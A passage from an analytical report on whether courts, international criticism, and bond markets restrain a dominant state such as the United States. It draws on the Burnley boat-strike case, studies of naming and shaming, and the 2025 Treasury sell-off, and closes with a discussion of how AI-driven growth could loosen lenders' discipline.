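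On 5 June the United States (2026) asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that the maritime law the families had relied on as its consent to be sued requires plaintiffs to sue in the district where they live or where the ship in question is. Because the two women live in Trinidad and had not blamed any ship, it said, no court in the United States could hear them, and their remedy "resides with Congress". The government also pointed out that neither woman was yet the legal representative of the dead man's estate. It warned that the case touched on diplomatic and military matters that belonged to the elected branches and might involve state secrets.

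*Cisco* came out 18 days later, and on 26 June the families filed a new version of their complaint that no longer relied on the Alien Tort Statute. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) also answers the argument about where to sue. It now relies on a 1925 law on damage caused by public vessels, which lets foreigners with no American home sue in any district if their own country would let Americans bring a similar case. The families argue that a drone launched from a warship counts as part of the ship. This may be their best answer on where to sue, but they will have to show that the strike came from a naval vessel, and the government controls most of the evidence.

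No judge has yet ruled on any of this. Court records in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Burnley v. United States* show that on 2 July the judge, Leo Sorokin, set aside the motion to dismiss because it concerned the old complaint. A week later, at both sides' request, he paused the case until courts in Trinidad finish dealing with the two estates. Joseph's family must first have him declared dead without a body. The pause was still in force in mid-November. When it ends, the families will file a third version of the complaint, and the government is expected to ask for dismissal again.

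If the case survives, the judge will probably have to decide whether the killings were wrongful, which depends on whether the United States was really at war with the cartels. Because a ruling against the government on that question would matter far beyond one boat, the government will argue strongly that no judge should answer it. When the case began, Burnley said her family hoped to get "some truth and closure", according to the ACLU of Massachusetts.

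### Leaving it to the elected branches

Barrett wrote in *Cisco* that the political branches or other international actors "may well provide redress" to victims of atrocities. The democratic argument for leaving the matter to them is serious. A judge sees one case at a time, cannot negotiate, and does not lose office if a ruling starts a trade dispute or ends an alliance. Foreign courts might also retaliate by allowing suits against Americans. Congress can weigh these risks and write a law with limits, as it did for torture. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, expects the ruling to return the number of such lawsuits to "not far from zero", its level for most of American history.

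The argument works best for cases like *Filártiga*, in which foreigners asked American courts to judge what one foreigner had done to another. It is much weaker when Americans caused the harm. The Abu Ghraib plaintiffs were Iraqis who wanted an American jury to judge an American contractor. In March the Fourth Circuit saw no foreign relations problem in that, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* explains.

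Outsiders also have no vote, and Congress has done more for victims who do. In 2016 it overrode President Barack Obama's veto to let the families of those killed on 11 September sue Saudi Arabia. Obama had warned that other countries might respond by allowing suits against the United States. Congress accepted that risk for American victims, though much the same worry about foreign relations now keeps foreigners out of American courts.

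Foreign victims have had less success with the elected branches. Congress has authorised the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on voluntary payments to civilians harmed by American operations, but the Pentagon made none in 2020. On 8 October 2025 the Senate rejected, by 51 votes to 48, a proposal to stop the boat strikes unless Congress authorised them. Six days later the missile hit the boat that Joseph's family believes was carrying him home. The close vote shows that foreigners can find allies among a superpower's legislators, but those senators had no obligation to Trinidadians, and few Americans were likely to base their votes on the issue.

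Congress could restore what *Cisco* removed by passing one short law listing the offences foreigners may sue over. It might do so if Americans wanted something in return. The 1925 law on public vessels lets foreigners sue if their own countries let Americans sue, so American shipowners have a reason to support access for foreigners. A superpower gains less from such a bargain when its citizens have less need of other countries' courts.

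## Whether criticism by peers and publics changes what powerful states do

Foreigners whose cases a superpower's courts will not hear can still publicise what it did to them. Grant and Keohane thought that criticism from other governments and damage to reputation were the only outside pressures that great powers consistently face. Campaigners apply this pressure deliberately by naming and shaming, which means publicly criticising a government to damage its reputation and so change its conduct. Campaigners have tried this on nearly every country, so researchers can check what happened afterwards, though they know much more about weak states than strong ones.

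### How criticism might work

A government may value a good reputation for its own sake, or because a bad one makes other governments warier of dealing with it. Keohane gives the example of Condoleezza Rice, who set out to repair America's reputation after becoming secretary of state in 2005. The United States accepted a central role for the UN in relief after the Indian Ocean tsunami, and agreed that the International Criminal Court could try crimes in Sudan. These concessions required little of Washington, and none reversed the policies that had damaged its reputation.

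Criticism from an ally can have more influence because it suggests that a useful relationship is at risk. Foreign criticism may also have the ripple effects among a state's own citizens that Keohane described. If these domestic effects matter most, democracies should be more responsive to criticism than dictatorships.

### Studies of criticised governments

Hafner-Burton (2008), in *Sticks and Stones*, ran the first global statistical test of whether criticism changes how states behave. For 145 countries from 1975 to 2000, she recorded whether Amnesty International, the press (*Newsweek* or *The Economist*) or the UN Commission on Human Rights had criticized the country each year. She then compared that criticism with the country's human rights record a year later, allowing for its earlier record, wealth, population, wars and type of government.

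Torture and disappearances tended to increase after criticism, while political rights, such as the right to a fair election, tended to improve. Both effects were small. Each additional source of criticism was associated with an increase of 0.047 on a torture scale from 0 to 2, so a country condemned by all three sources would score about 0.14 worse than one condemned by none. In her main model, the gain in political rights after one year was too small to distinguish from chance. After three years it was clearer, at 0.07 per source on a scale from 0 to 6.

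Hafner-Burton suggests that a ruler can call an election more easily than he can stop every policeman from beating prisoners. Some rulers also make a concession that foreigners can see and then use violence to stay in power despite it. Robert Mugabe's government held an election in Zimbabwe in 2008, but government supporters beat and tortured opponents until the opposition candidate withdrew.

These figures do not prove that criticism makes torture worse, because critics concentrate on governments that are already abusive or about to become so. Suppose a country's police killed 100 people last year and would kill 200 this year, before an election, but kill 150 because Amnesty criticises the government. The criticism has saved 50 lives, but a researcher comparing the two years would find that killings rose by half. Publicity can also expose hidden abuses, making a country's record look worse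 when only the reporting has improved. Hafner-Burton tried to correct for the critics' choice of targets, using factors that affect how much attention a country gets, such as the size of its armed forces. Her corrected estimates for killing and torture were too imprecise to settle the question.

The political scientist Matthew Krain reached a more hopeful result in a 2012 article on genocides and political mass killings under way between 1976 and 2008. He found that the death toll tended to fall after criticism from the same kinds of source. This may be because governments usually organise mass killing from the top and can therefore scale it back, whereas scattered local officials often carry out torture. But mass killings also subside when the killers win their war or have few victims left, and international attention may peak just before that happens.

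In *Shaming and Blaming*, Murdie and Davis (2012) used Reuters news reports to record public criticism of governments in about 130 countries by more than 400 human rights organisations between 1992 and 2004. As they explain in OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming*, criticism from these organisations alone brought no improvement. Governments treated people better when the criticism coincided with a strong presence of rights groups inside the country, or with pressure from other governments, international bodies or prominent individuals. This outside pressure mattered more than local groups and could work even without them.

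Criticism of a superpower lacks the threat of sanctions or armed intervention that seems to make criticism work elsewhere. Murdie and Peksen found that campaigning by rights groups raises the likelihood of economic sanctions (*The impact of human rights INGO activities on economic sanctions*, 2013) and of armed intervention (*The impact of human rights ingo shaming on humanitarian interventions*, 2014), though the second study covered only non-Western countries. Few governments would impose serious sanctions on the United States or China over human rights, and none would invade.

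The studies also give little support to ripple effects. Hafner-Burton found that democracies responded to criticism no better than other governments. Cullen Hendrix and Wendy Wong found in *When Is the Pen Truly Mighty?* (2012) that autocracies were more sensitive to it than democracies. They argued that foreign critics reveal less where opposition parties and a free press already expose abuses. But this research mostly measures how governments treat people living under their rule. An American newspaper can investigate an American prison much more easily than an air strike in Yemen, so foreign critics may have more to add when the victims are outsiders.

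Averages across 145 countries are also a poor guide to great powers, because each country counts equally and nearly all of them are weak or middling. In 2000, Amnesty's ten most intense campaigns included those against the United States, Britain, Russia and China. If criticism fails to move these governments, a lack of criticism is unlikely to be the reason.

### The UN's peer review

Governments judge one another most systematically in the Universal Periodic Review, which the UN Human Rights Council runs. Every few years each UN member presents a report on its own human rights record, and any other member may recommend changes. The state under review must then say publicly which recommendations it accepts.

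In *The relational politics of shame*, Terman and Voeten (2017) analysed 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions. They measured how close two governments were by their votes in the UN General Assembly, and also looked at alliances, arms sales and aid. Friendly governments went easier on one another. When Tunisia came up for review in 2008, less than three years before Tunisians overthrew their president, more than 50 of the 64 countries that spoke used their time to congratulate it, and Japan called it a model of democracy.

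When friendly governments did criticise, they had more influence than others. Governments accepted 96% of recommendations that offered praise or asked for almost nothing, but only 56% of those that asked them to change their behaviour. These demanding recommendations were about eight percentage points more likely to be accepted when they came from a government whose voting record was more similar to the recipient's by one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely countries differ) than otherwise comparable ones. Those from a country that supplied the recipient with weapons were six or seven points more likely to be accepted. The evidence that formal alliances and aid made a difference was weaker.

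Terman and Voeten conclude that political bias is part of how the process works. A state that criticizes a friend takes a risk and so probably means what it says, while criticism from a rival is expected. Their comparison of friends and rivals allows for the subject and severity of each recommendation. Even so, friends may seem more persuasive than they are if they choose demands they know the government is ready to meet.

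Leverage of this kind mostly favours strong states. A country that buys American weapons has reason to listen to the United States, which itself buys few foreign weapons it could not do without. Dependence also discourages criticism. One African diplomat, whom Terman and Voeten quote from earlier research, said he would think twice before criticising donors such as the United States and Britain.

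Governments also fail to carry out many of the recommendations they accept. After its first review, the United States endorsed calls to close the prison at Guantánamo Bay, but the prison is still open. UPR Info, a group that monitors the reviews, found that after two and a half years governments had at least partly carried out 48% of the recommendations they had accepted, compared with 19% of those they had not. Some of that gap must reflect governments accepting what they already planned to do.

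### The American boycott

The United States took part in its first three Universal Periodic Reviews, in 2010, 2015 and 2020. In August 2025 it announced that it would boycott the fourth, and it sent nobody on 7 November (Northeastern University School of Law, *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review*, 2025). The UN Human Rights Council urged it to cooperate and moved the review to November 2026.

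On 10 November 2026 the United States again missed its UN human rights review. No country had missed its review twice in the nearly 20 years since the process began, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026). Israel missed its review in early 2013 but went through it ten months later, TRT World reported. A State Department spokesperson called the UN Human Rights Council an "irredeemable body" that makes "a mockery of human rights", according to CBS News (2026).

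Human Rights Watch wants other governments to impose consequences, and ISHR's *US skipping mandatory review requires immediate response from UN Human Rights Council* (2026) asks the Council to act at once. EconoTimes' *U.S. Skips U.N. Human Rights Review for Second Straight Year* (2026) reports that the Council has put off discussing its response until early 2027, and that there are fears other countries will follow the American example.

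A government that did not mind criticism at all could have attended, listened for three and a half hours and rejected every recommendation. The boycott suggests that the administration either disliked the occasion or saw some gain at home in refusing it. It also shows how much the review depends on consent. The country with the least to fear from its peers was the first to refuse altogether, after 17 years in which every country had gone through with the review. Many observers had taken that record as a sign that governments cared what their peers thought.

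### When criticism backfires

In *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, Terman (2023) developed the idea about friends and rivals into a theory of backlash. Governments criticise rivals freely, whether or not they care about the victims, because they have little to lose and may hurt the rival. People in the target country take the criticism as an insult from an enemy, so their leaders gain support by defying it and lose support by giving way. Criticism from a friend is harder to dismiss, but friends keep quiet to protect trade or security. Criticism therefore comes most often from rivals, even though theirs is the least likely to help.

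In one of Terman's cases, Ugandan President Yoweri Museveni signed a harsh law against homosexuality in 2014 after the United States had publicly threatened consequences. The Ugandan journalist Andrew Mwenda said Museveni signed it because of the threat. Some leaders may even invite condemnation. In CISAC's *State shaming often ineffective*, Terman suggests that Vladimir Putin probably gained support at home from the Western outcry over Russia's law against "gay propaganda".

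She also questions whether local activists always benefit from foreign help. When a Nigerian court sentenced Amina Lawal to death by stoning for adultery in 2002, a worldwide campaign spread false information about the case. Aloisi (2024), in a review of *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, recounts that Nigerian activists then faced retaliation and asked the foreigners to stop. Murdie and Davis would expect a country with active rights groups to respond better to criticism, but the criticism can also harm those groups.

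There is less evidence that criticism from friendly states works. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, the United States was slow to criticise Saudi Arabia, an important partner. Terman credits later American pressure with the release of some Saudi dissidents, and thinks more pressure would have brought further reforms. The releases are consistent with her theory, but they were also an easy way for the kingdom to please Washington without changing how it treats its critics.

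An experiment in China shows who is likely to react against foreign criticism. In *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) asked 1,163 Chinese internet users in June 2021 which of three news stories they would like to read. One was about American condemnation of China's response to COVID-19. He then randomly gave each person either that story or one about monster films, regardless of their choice.

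About a third of participants chose to read the criticism, and they tended to be less nationalistic. Reading it had almost no effect on them. Among those who had chosen something else, reading the criticism raised satisfaction with the government and pride in the country by roughly three to five percentage points. But it did not improve their opinion of how China had handled COVID-19, and it made them five or six points more willing to support independent inquiries into the early outbreak.

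Earlier experiments showed everyone the criticism, so they may exaggerate the backlash in places where most people would never see it. In China, the government strongly influences who sees it. It can censor an embarrassing report, or spread a clumsy one to the people it will anger most.

### American opinion

American voters could restrain their government on behalf of outsiders if foreign criticism reached and persuaded them. Terman's surveys suggest that it doesn't persuade them. Keen (2025), reviewing Terman's *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, quotes her finding that Americans largely supported international human rights criticism "until their own country was targeted". Criticism of the United States also made them less willing to mobilise for human rights.

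Other experiments have had more mixed results. Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace reported in 2016 that Americans became less supportive of drone strikes when they heard that the strikes broke international law, and that doubts about whether the strikes worked made less difference. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz found in 2022 that foreign criticism could increase Americans' support for keeping their country's promises under the Paris climate agreement.

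Opinions on torture seem harder to shift. Wallace found in 2013 that information about international law modestly reduced support for torture, but in 2016 Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg found no statistically significant effect from telling people that torture violated international law or the US Constitution. Just over half of those who heard neither argument supported torture. Many Americans had made up their minds about it after 2001, whereas few had thought much about the law on drones.

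Both sets of results could be right, because people may accept a claim that the government has broken a promise or a law but resent an accusation by a foreign rival. Even the favourable experiments measure what people say minutes after reading one side of an argument, whereas outside the survey the government also responds. In Búzás and Bassan-Nygate (2024), *Race, shaming, and international human rights*, governments that replied by accusing their critics of racism recovered some, but not all, of the public support they had lost.

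### American detention after 2001

The CIA's secret prisons provide a fuller test, because investigators later read the agency's own files. The *Washington Post* revealed in November 2005 that some of the prisons were in eastern Europe. In September 2006 President George W. Bush admitted the programme existed and moved the remaining 14 prisoners to Guantánamo Bay. The US Senate intelligence committee concluded in 2014 that the programme had effectively ended by 2006 because of press disclosures, declining cooperation from other countries, and legal and oversight concerns.

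Publicity worked largely by making host governments afraid to keep CIA prisons on their soil. According to the committee, pressure from host governments or public revelations forced the CIA to move its prisoners out of all but one of the countries that had held them. The agency needed these governments' consent, and they had to face their own voters and neighbours. But criticism does not fully explain the programme's decline. The CIA took in only six new prisoners after 2004, so the programme was already shrinking before the *Post* published its story. The hosts' reluctance also did not lead to punishment for the torture, and no senior American official went to prison for it.

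Britain's complaints about Guantánamo plainly had more effect than Yemen's. Britain was America's closest ally in Iraq, and all nine British prisoners had gone home by January 2005. Four years later, Yemenis made up about 40% of the roughly 240 men still held there. British influence was not the only reason for the difference, because American officials also doubted that Yemen could monitor returning prisoners.

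International criticism had a visible effect for a while. Both main candidates in the 2008 presidential election wanted to close Guantánamo, partly because it had damaged America's image. But in May 2009 the Senate voted 90 to 6 against paying for the closure, after opponents warned that prisoners might come to the United States. Despite worldwide condemnation, the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that torturing suspected terrorists was often or sometimes justified rose from 43% in July 2004 to 49% in April 2009.

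### The French nuclear tests

France faced a broader campaign in 1995. In June its new president, Jacques Chirac, announced that France would conduct up to eight underground nuclear tests in French Polynesia by the following May. Australia and New Zealand recalled their ambassadors, consumers in several countries boycotted French wine, and rioters burned much of Tahiti's airport after the first explosion in September. The International Court of Justice refused to reopen New Zealand's old case over French testing. In December the UN General Assembly passed a resolution deploring the tests, and most of France's European Union partners voted for it. Polls showed that most French people opposed the tests too.

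Chirac carried out six tests and stopped in January 1996, saying France had the data it needed. In September 1996, France signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, and it has not tested a weapon since.

Chirac had always said that this series would be the last and that France would then sign a test ban, so the protests did not force him to give up testing. They may have led France to hold two fewer tests and finish a few months earlier. They may also have influenced the terms of the ban, since France announced in August 1995, at the height of the protests, that it would support a ban on tests of any size. Until then, several nuclear powers had wanted exceptions for small ones. France still carried out most of the tests it had planned, although the critics included allies, neighbours and customers, and much of the French public already agreed with them.

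### Criticism during the Cold War

Criticism from a rival has influenced the United States before, although Terman's theory implies that it should fail. In the late 1940s and 1950s, Soviet broadcasts and newspapers across Asia and Africa prominently covered racial segregation in the American South. American diplomats reported that they were losing friends because of it. In December 1952 the Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to end segregation in schools, arguing partly that discrimination supplied "grist for the Communist propaganda mills". When the Court did so in 1954, the government's Voice of America radio service broadcast the news in 34 languages within the hour.

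The legal historian Mary Dudziak shows in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) that the damage to America's image gave presidents a reason to support civil rights reform independent of any sympathy for the victims of discrimination. Black Americans did most of the work of winning reform, and as citizens they could sue and, in much of the country, vote. But they also used the foreign criticism, which is close to what Keohane means by ripple effects. The criticism had force because the Soviet Union was competing with the United States for the loyalty of newly independent countries, which Washington feared losing.

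## Whether lenders and markets discipline a dominant state

The United States no longer competes with the Soviet Union for international approval, but it still borrows from foreigners, who held $9.348 trillion of its government debt in March 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *Japan, China lead declines in foreign holdings of Treasuries in March* (2026). Grant and Keohane claimed in 2005 that large, powerful states do not depend on markets. If they were wrong, lenders might restrain a government that ignores judges and critics.

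### How bondholders constrain a government

A government that spends more than it collects in taxes covers the gap by selling bonds, which promise fixed payments. Investors cannot give the government orders, but they can refuse to pay full price. A $1,000 bond that pays $40 a year gives its buyer a return, or yield, of 4%. If nervous investors will pay only $800 for it, the same $40 is a return of 5%, and the government has to offer at least that much on new bonds. Interest rates on mortgages and business loans then rise too, which voters notice.

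Market pressure forced Britain's prime minister, Liz Truss, out of office in 2022. Her government announced £45 billion of tax cuts in September without explaining how it would pay for them. Yields on long-term British bonds rose by more than a percentage point within days, the Bank of England had to step in, and Truss resigned in October.

The American political scientist Layna Mosley used interviews with bond investors and statistics on interest rates to study what those investors look at. In *Room to Move* (2000), she found that their pressure on rich democracies is strong but narrow. Investors watch inflation and the size of the deficit closely, but mostly do not care how governments spend the money. Her book *Global Capital and National Governments* (2003) extends the comparison to poorer countries, where investors also examine what the government spends money on, how it regulates labour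 and who might win the next election. Default is a real possibility in these countries, and any of these things could make it more likely.

Lenders therefore intrude most on the governments that are already easiest to hold to account. They give a rich country wide freedom as long as its budget and inflation look under control. None of the indicators Mosley found them watching in rich countries measures harm to foreigners.

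### The privilege of issuing the world's money

The United States has more freedom than other rich countries because it issues the main reserve currency, the money that other countries' central banks keep for emergencies. Just under 60% of the world's reserves are in dollars, down from about 70% in 2000, and central banks hold much of this in Treasuries (US government bonds). In the 1960s the French finance minister, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, complained that the dollar's role gave America an "exorbitant privilege".

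Part of the privilege is that the United States owes dollars, which its own central bank can create. It never has to default for lack of them, although creating too many would cause inflation. By contrast, when Indonesia's currency collapsed in 1997, companies there that had borrowed dollars suddenly owed far more in rupiah. Another part is that investors tend to buy Treasuries when they are frightened, even if the trouble is American, as they did in 2008 after American mortgages set off a worldwide financial crisis.

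Because Treasuries are safe and easy to sell, investors accept a slightly lower return on them. Economists call this reduction the convenience yield. Acharya and Laarits (2025), in *Tariff War Shock and the Convenience Yield of US Treasuries*, report that most estimates for long-term bonds fall between 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points. Their own measure averages 0.24 points on ten-year bonds. At that rate, the US government would save about $19 billion a year on the roughly $8 trillion of Treasuries with more than five years left to run, which is small next to a federal interest bill approaching $1 trillion. The ability to borrow heavily in a crisis, when other governments are losing their lenders, is probably worth much more.

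Fiscal accountability barely constrains a dominant state because that state is usually the funder. In October 2025 the US Treasury gave Argentina a $20 billion credit line, and President Donald Trump said the United States would be less generous if President Javier Milei's side lost the coming election. No foreign government can put similar financial pressure on American voters.

Britain was in Argentina's position in 1956, after it invaded Egypt with France and Israel to seize the Suez Canal. The pound came under heavy pressure, and the United States blocked an IMF loan until Britain agreed in early December to withdraw. The IMF then promptly made about $1.3 billion available. Blocking the loan did stop a powerful state from harming outsiders, but a government blocked it for a political aim, and Britain was no longer the dominant state.

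### The week in April 2025

Trump announced the highest American import duties in a century on 2 April 2025. *The Bond Market Has Spoken* (2025), a note to clients from the Japanese bank MUFG, reports that the yield on ten-year Treasuries fell from 4.17% to 3.99% as investors looked for safety, then jumped to 4.51%, the largest three-day rise since 2001. On 9 April, Trump paused most of the new tariffs for 90 days, though not those on China.

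On the day of the tariff pause, Trump said of the bond market, "I saw last night where people were getting a little queasy" (The Hill, *Why Trump and others are worried about the bond market*). Stein (2025), a Harvard economist and former Federal Reserve governor, saw "little doubt" that worries about bonds had driven the pause. Trump later told *Time* that he had not been worried (Fox Business, *Trump 'wasn't worried' about the bond market tsunami*), but his remark on the day is better evidence than a denial made after critics had called the pause a retreat. Share prices had also fallen by more than 11% by 8 April, but he had not changed course during the days they were falling.

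How far the jump in yields counts as a judgement on American policy depends on what caused it. Some of the selling came from investment funds that had borrowed heavily to bet that long-term Treasuries would do better than contracts tied to interest rates. When the bet went wrong after the tariff announcement, the funds had to sell quickly to limit their losses. Perli (2025), who manages the Federal Reserve's bond portfolio, thought in *Recent Developments in Treasury Market Liquidity and Funding Conditions* that these sales probably made the rise in yields worse. He found no evidence for another popular explanation, that funds were abandoning a much larger set of trades between Treasuries and Treasury futures.

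Acharya and Laarits found that foreigners also withdrew $47 billion from long-term Treasuries in April, when they would typically have added about that much. Private investors seem to have done the selling, because foreign central banks bought about $6 billion, according to Funds Society. The Kansas City Fed, part of America's central bank, estimated from an average of several studies that foreign sales of $141 billion in a month would raise yields by 0.57 percentage points. At that rate, sales of $47 billion would add about 0.19 points, more than half of the 0.3-point rise in long-term yields between 2 and 11 April. This estimate is rough, because the figures are monthly and some of the selling may have come after the pause.

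Fear of inflation, which tariffs might have been expected to cause, explains only about a quarter of the rise in yields since the previous September, according to Georgetown University's *What is the Bond Market Telling Us* (2025). Most of the rest was extra payment for the risk of holding long-term American debt. Acharya and Laarits also found that expected inflation barely moved in April, while the convenience yield on ten-year bonds fell below zero for the first time in records going back to 2005. Li and Xie (2026), in *Trade Policy Surprises and U.S. Convenience Yields*, used bets on the website Polymarket to measure how far each tariff announcement surprised people, and found that unexpected increases lowered the convenience yield on Treasuries of every maturity. The uncertainty that tariffs created mattered more to lenders than the revenue they brought in, which should have been reassuring.

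So the 2005 claim was too strong, since a superpower changed an important policy within a week when its borrowing costs rose. But lenders obtained less than the headlines suggested, because the government kept much of the policy. Fortune (2025) reported that a 10% tariff on nearly all trading partners remained, along with 125% on China, and that the ten-year yield was back at 4.48% two days after the pause. A year later the average American tariff was 11.8%, compared with 2.4% in January 2025. Investors had stopped charging extra for the policy by October, when the yield on 30-year bonds was back at its old level.

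### Greenland and the threat to sell America

In January 2026 some Europeans proposed using American debt as a weapon, after Trump threatened eight European countries with new 10% tariffs for opposing American control of Greenland, a Danish territory. *‘Weaponizing’ $10 Trillion Of US Assets Is Tough Ask For Europe* quotes George Saravelos, a currency analyst at Deutsche Bank, who called reliance on foreign money America's "one key weakness" and doubted that Europeans would remain so willing to supply it.

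Europeans held about $3.6 trillion of Treasuries, roughly a tenth of the market, according to figures in Fortune (2026). But selling that much would have driven down the value of their remaining holdings as they sold. European governments also could not simply order a sale. Norway's sovereign wealth fund is a very large public investor, but private funds, insurers and individuals own most of the American assets in Europe, and some of those assets belong to people elsewhere who keep them in European accounts.

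The actual sales were small. AkademikerPension, a Danish fund for academics, said on 20 January that it would sell its $100 million of Treasuries by the end of the month. Its investment director blamed poor American public finances and said the decision was not directly related to the dispute, according to Reuters' *Danish pension fund to divest its U.S. Treasuries* (2026). The fund also said that the law obliges it to seek the best return, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Danish Pension to Sell Off All US Bonds Over 'Weak' US Finances*. That duty would have made it hard for the fund to announce a sale for political reasons.

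Other Nordic funds had begun selling earlier. PFA, Denmark's largest pension fund, sold its Treasuries in 2025 and blamed American trade policy and Trump's challenges to the central bank's independence, according to IPE, a pensions magazine. Lærernes Pension, the Danish teachers' fund, sold Treasuries in December and bought German bonds, which paid slightly more after the cost of hedging against currency movements. Asia Asset Management's *Some European pension funds sell US Treasuries* (2026) puts the sale at about $560 million.

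"Denmark's investment in U.S. Treasury bonds, like Denmark itself, is irrelevant," the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in Davos (Fortune, 2026). He put Danish holdings at less than $100 million, though the teachers' fund alone had just sold more than five times as much. But he was right that Danes could not move the market by themselves.

The ten-year yield rose from 4.24% before the threat to 4.30% on 20 January, then fell to 4.25% the next day, when Trump withdrew the threat (Fortune 2026). The rise of 0.06 percentage points was about a ninth of the jump in April 2025. Shares fell more noticeably, and European governments were preparing their own tariffs, so there is little reason to think bondholders caused the withdrawal.

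Official figures show no general flight of foreign investors from American assets afterwards. Foreigners bought a net $63.5 billion of long-term American securities that January, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury International Capital Data for January* (2026), and the buyers included foreign governments and central banks. With short-term securities and bank transfers included, there was a net outflow of $25 billion, but foreign holdings of Treasuries still reached a record in February. In May, foreigners' net purchases of long-term securities came to $262.8 billion, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury International Capital Data for May* (2026). These statistics are based on where an account is held, so they cannot show exactly which country's investors bought or sold.

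### What investors punish

The tariffs of April 2025 would have hurt many outsiders badly. Lesotho is a small and very poor country in southern Africa whose factories sew jeans for American shops. It faced a rate of 50%, which fell to 10% during the pause and later settled at 15%. Its garment workers gained from the bond market's reaction, but only because the announcement that threatened their jobs also threatened the value of American debt.

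In March 2025 the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, cancelled 83% of the programmes of USAID, the country's aid agency, including many that supplied food and medicine to poor people abroad. Bondholders had no financial reason to object, because the cuts saved money. They also did not punish the United States for invading Iraq. In June 2003, three months after the invasion began, it could borrow for ten years at about 3.1%, its lowest rate in more than four decades. Investors at the time were worried about falling prices and expected the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates.

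Investors sometimes react to a war. Acharya and Laarits found that the convenience yield on ten-year Treasuries fell below zero again during the conflict with Iran in March and April 2026, and foreign holdings of Treasuries fell 1.5% in March. But expected inflation played a larger part than it had a year earlier. A war that killed as many people without threatening to raise prices would have given lenders less reason to sell.

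Grant and Keohane saw little reason to expect shareholders to object when a company gains at outsiders' expense, and the same is true of a government's creditors. A bondholder wants repayment in money that has kept its value. If the government seizes a foreign port and the port makes a profit, the bondholder is safer.

Campaigners have occasionally made an injustice expensive enough for lenders to care about it. In July 1985 Chase Manhattan, a New York bank, stopped renewing short-term loans to South African borrowers, after a year of unrest and a long campaign against investment in the apartheid state. Other banks followed, the currency collapsed, and the government suspended repayments. Chase's chief executive said the bank had acted to protect its assets and had never intended to bring about change in South Africa. The tactic worked because South Africa owed foreign banks dollars that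 they could demand at short notice. The United States is not vulnerable in the same way, because it can create the currency it owes.

### How AI could weaken the discipline

Lenders can frighten a government only if higher interest makes its debt harder to carry, and that depends on how fast its economy grows. Suppose the debt equals *d* times GDP, a country's yearly output. Over a year, interest at rate *r* multiplies the debt by 1 + *r*, while growth at rate *g* multiplies GDP by 1 + *g*. Without any other borrowing or repayment, the ratio becomes *d*(1 + *r*) ÷ (1 + *g*). Subtracting the original *d*, and then the primary surplus (taxes minus all spending except interest, as a share of GDP), gives

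*change in the debt ratio = d(r − g) ÷ (1 + g) − primary surplus*

The table applies this to a debt of 100% of GDP, about what the US government owes investors. The last column assumes a primary deficit of 3% of GDP, roughly the recent US level.

| Average interest rate | Growth | Yearly change with no primary deficit | Yearly change with a 3% primary deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 0 | +3.0 points |
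| 6% | 4% | +1.9 points | +4.9 points |
| 6% | 10% | −3.6 points | −0.6 points |
| 12% | 10% | +1.8 points | +4.8 points |

At 4% growth, a rise in the interest rate from 4% to 6% is a serious punishment. To keep it from raising the debt ratio, Congress would have to raise taxes or cut spending by a total of 1.9% of GDP every year, or about $600 billion in an economy the size of America's. If AI raised growth to 10%, the government could pay the same 6% and its debt ratio would still fall by 3.6 points a year with a balanced primary budget. Even if it kept running a primary deficit of 3% of GDP, the ratio would fall slightly.

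A sell-off also raises the government's borrowing costs slowly, because Treasuries have an average life of about six years and the government pays the old rate on each bond until it refinances the debt. Faster growth would help its finances immediately. A government in the middle of an AI boom might therefore ignore a sell-off that would have alarmed it in 2025, although higher mortgage rates would still annoy voters.

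Growth helps less if the government cannot tax it. The United States taxes wages more heavily than most income from capital. If AI replaced many workers and the gains went mainly to shareholders, revenue could grow more slowly than the economy, and the primary deficit would widen unless Congress changed the tax system.

### Why a fast-growing state might still need lenders

Fast growth may itself raise interest rates. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, who first set out this argument in 2023, reason that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Lenders then have to be offered more. In the standard model they use, and leaving inflation aside,

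*interest rate = impatience + θ × growth*

where impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. With impatience at 2% and θ at 1, growth of 10% brings an interest rate of 12%. That is the last row of the table, where the debt ratio rises despite the boom. If θ is above 1, interest rates rise by more than growth does, and the boom makes the debt harder to carry.

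This objection is strong if the whole world's growth speeds up together, but weaker if AI lets one country outgrow the rest, as some economic models allow. Savers in slow-growing countries would not expect to become rich, so they would have no reason to save less, and many would want to invest in the faster-growing country. Their savings could hold the leading state's interest rate below its growth rate.

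An AI lead also requires enormous investment in data centres, chips and power stations before it earns a return, and some of that money is foreign. Foreigners owned $19.8 trillion of American shares in June 2025, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Preliminary Report on Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities at End-June 2025* (2026). Monex's *In the News* reports that they bought a net $658.5 billion of shares during 2025, compared with $442.7 billion of Treasury notes and bonds. Most of the share purchases are of existing shares from other investors, but they raise share prices, which makes new capital cheaper for the companies building AI. If foreigners stopped buying, the build-out would cost more and might slow down.

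Lenders and investors who wanted to discipline a state that leads in AI would have to withhold money from its AI companies early, because a company whose AI already earned large profits could pay for its own expansion. They would also have to give up a share of those profits. An investor who expects one country to win the AI race has a reason to own more of its companies, however badly that country treats other people.

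Governments with money to invest are better placed than private savers to attach conditions. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, was one of the first funders of Stargate, the American data-centre venture that OpenAI announced in January 2025. That May, the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed to build a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates promised to finance data centres in America at least as large. The Emirates wanted advanced American chips in return.

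## How AI superiority could take away other states' leverage

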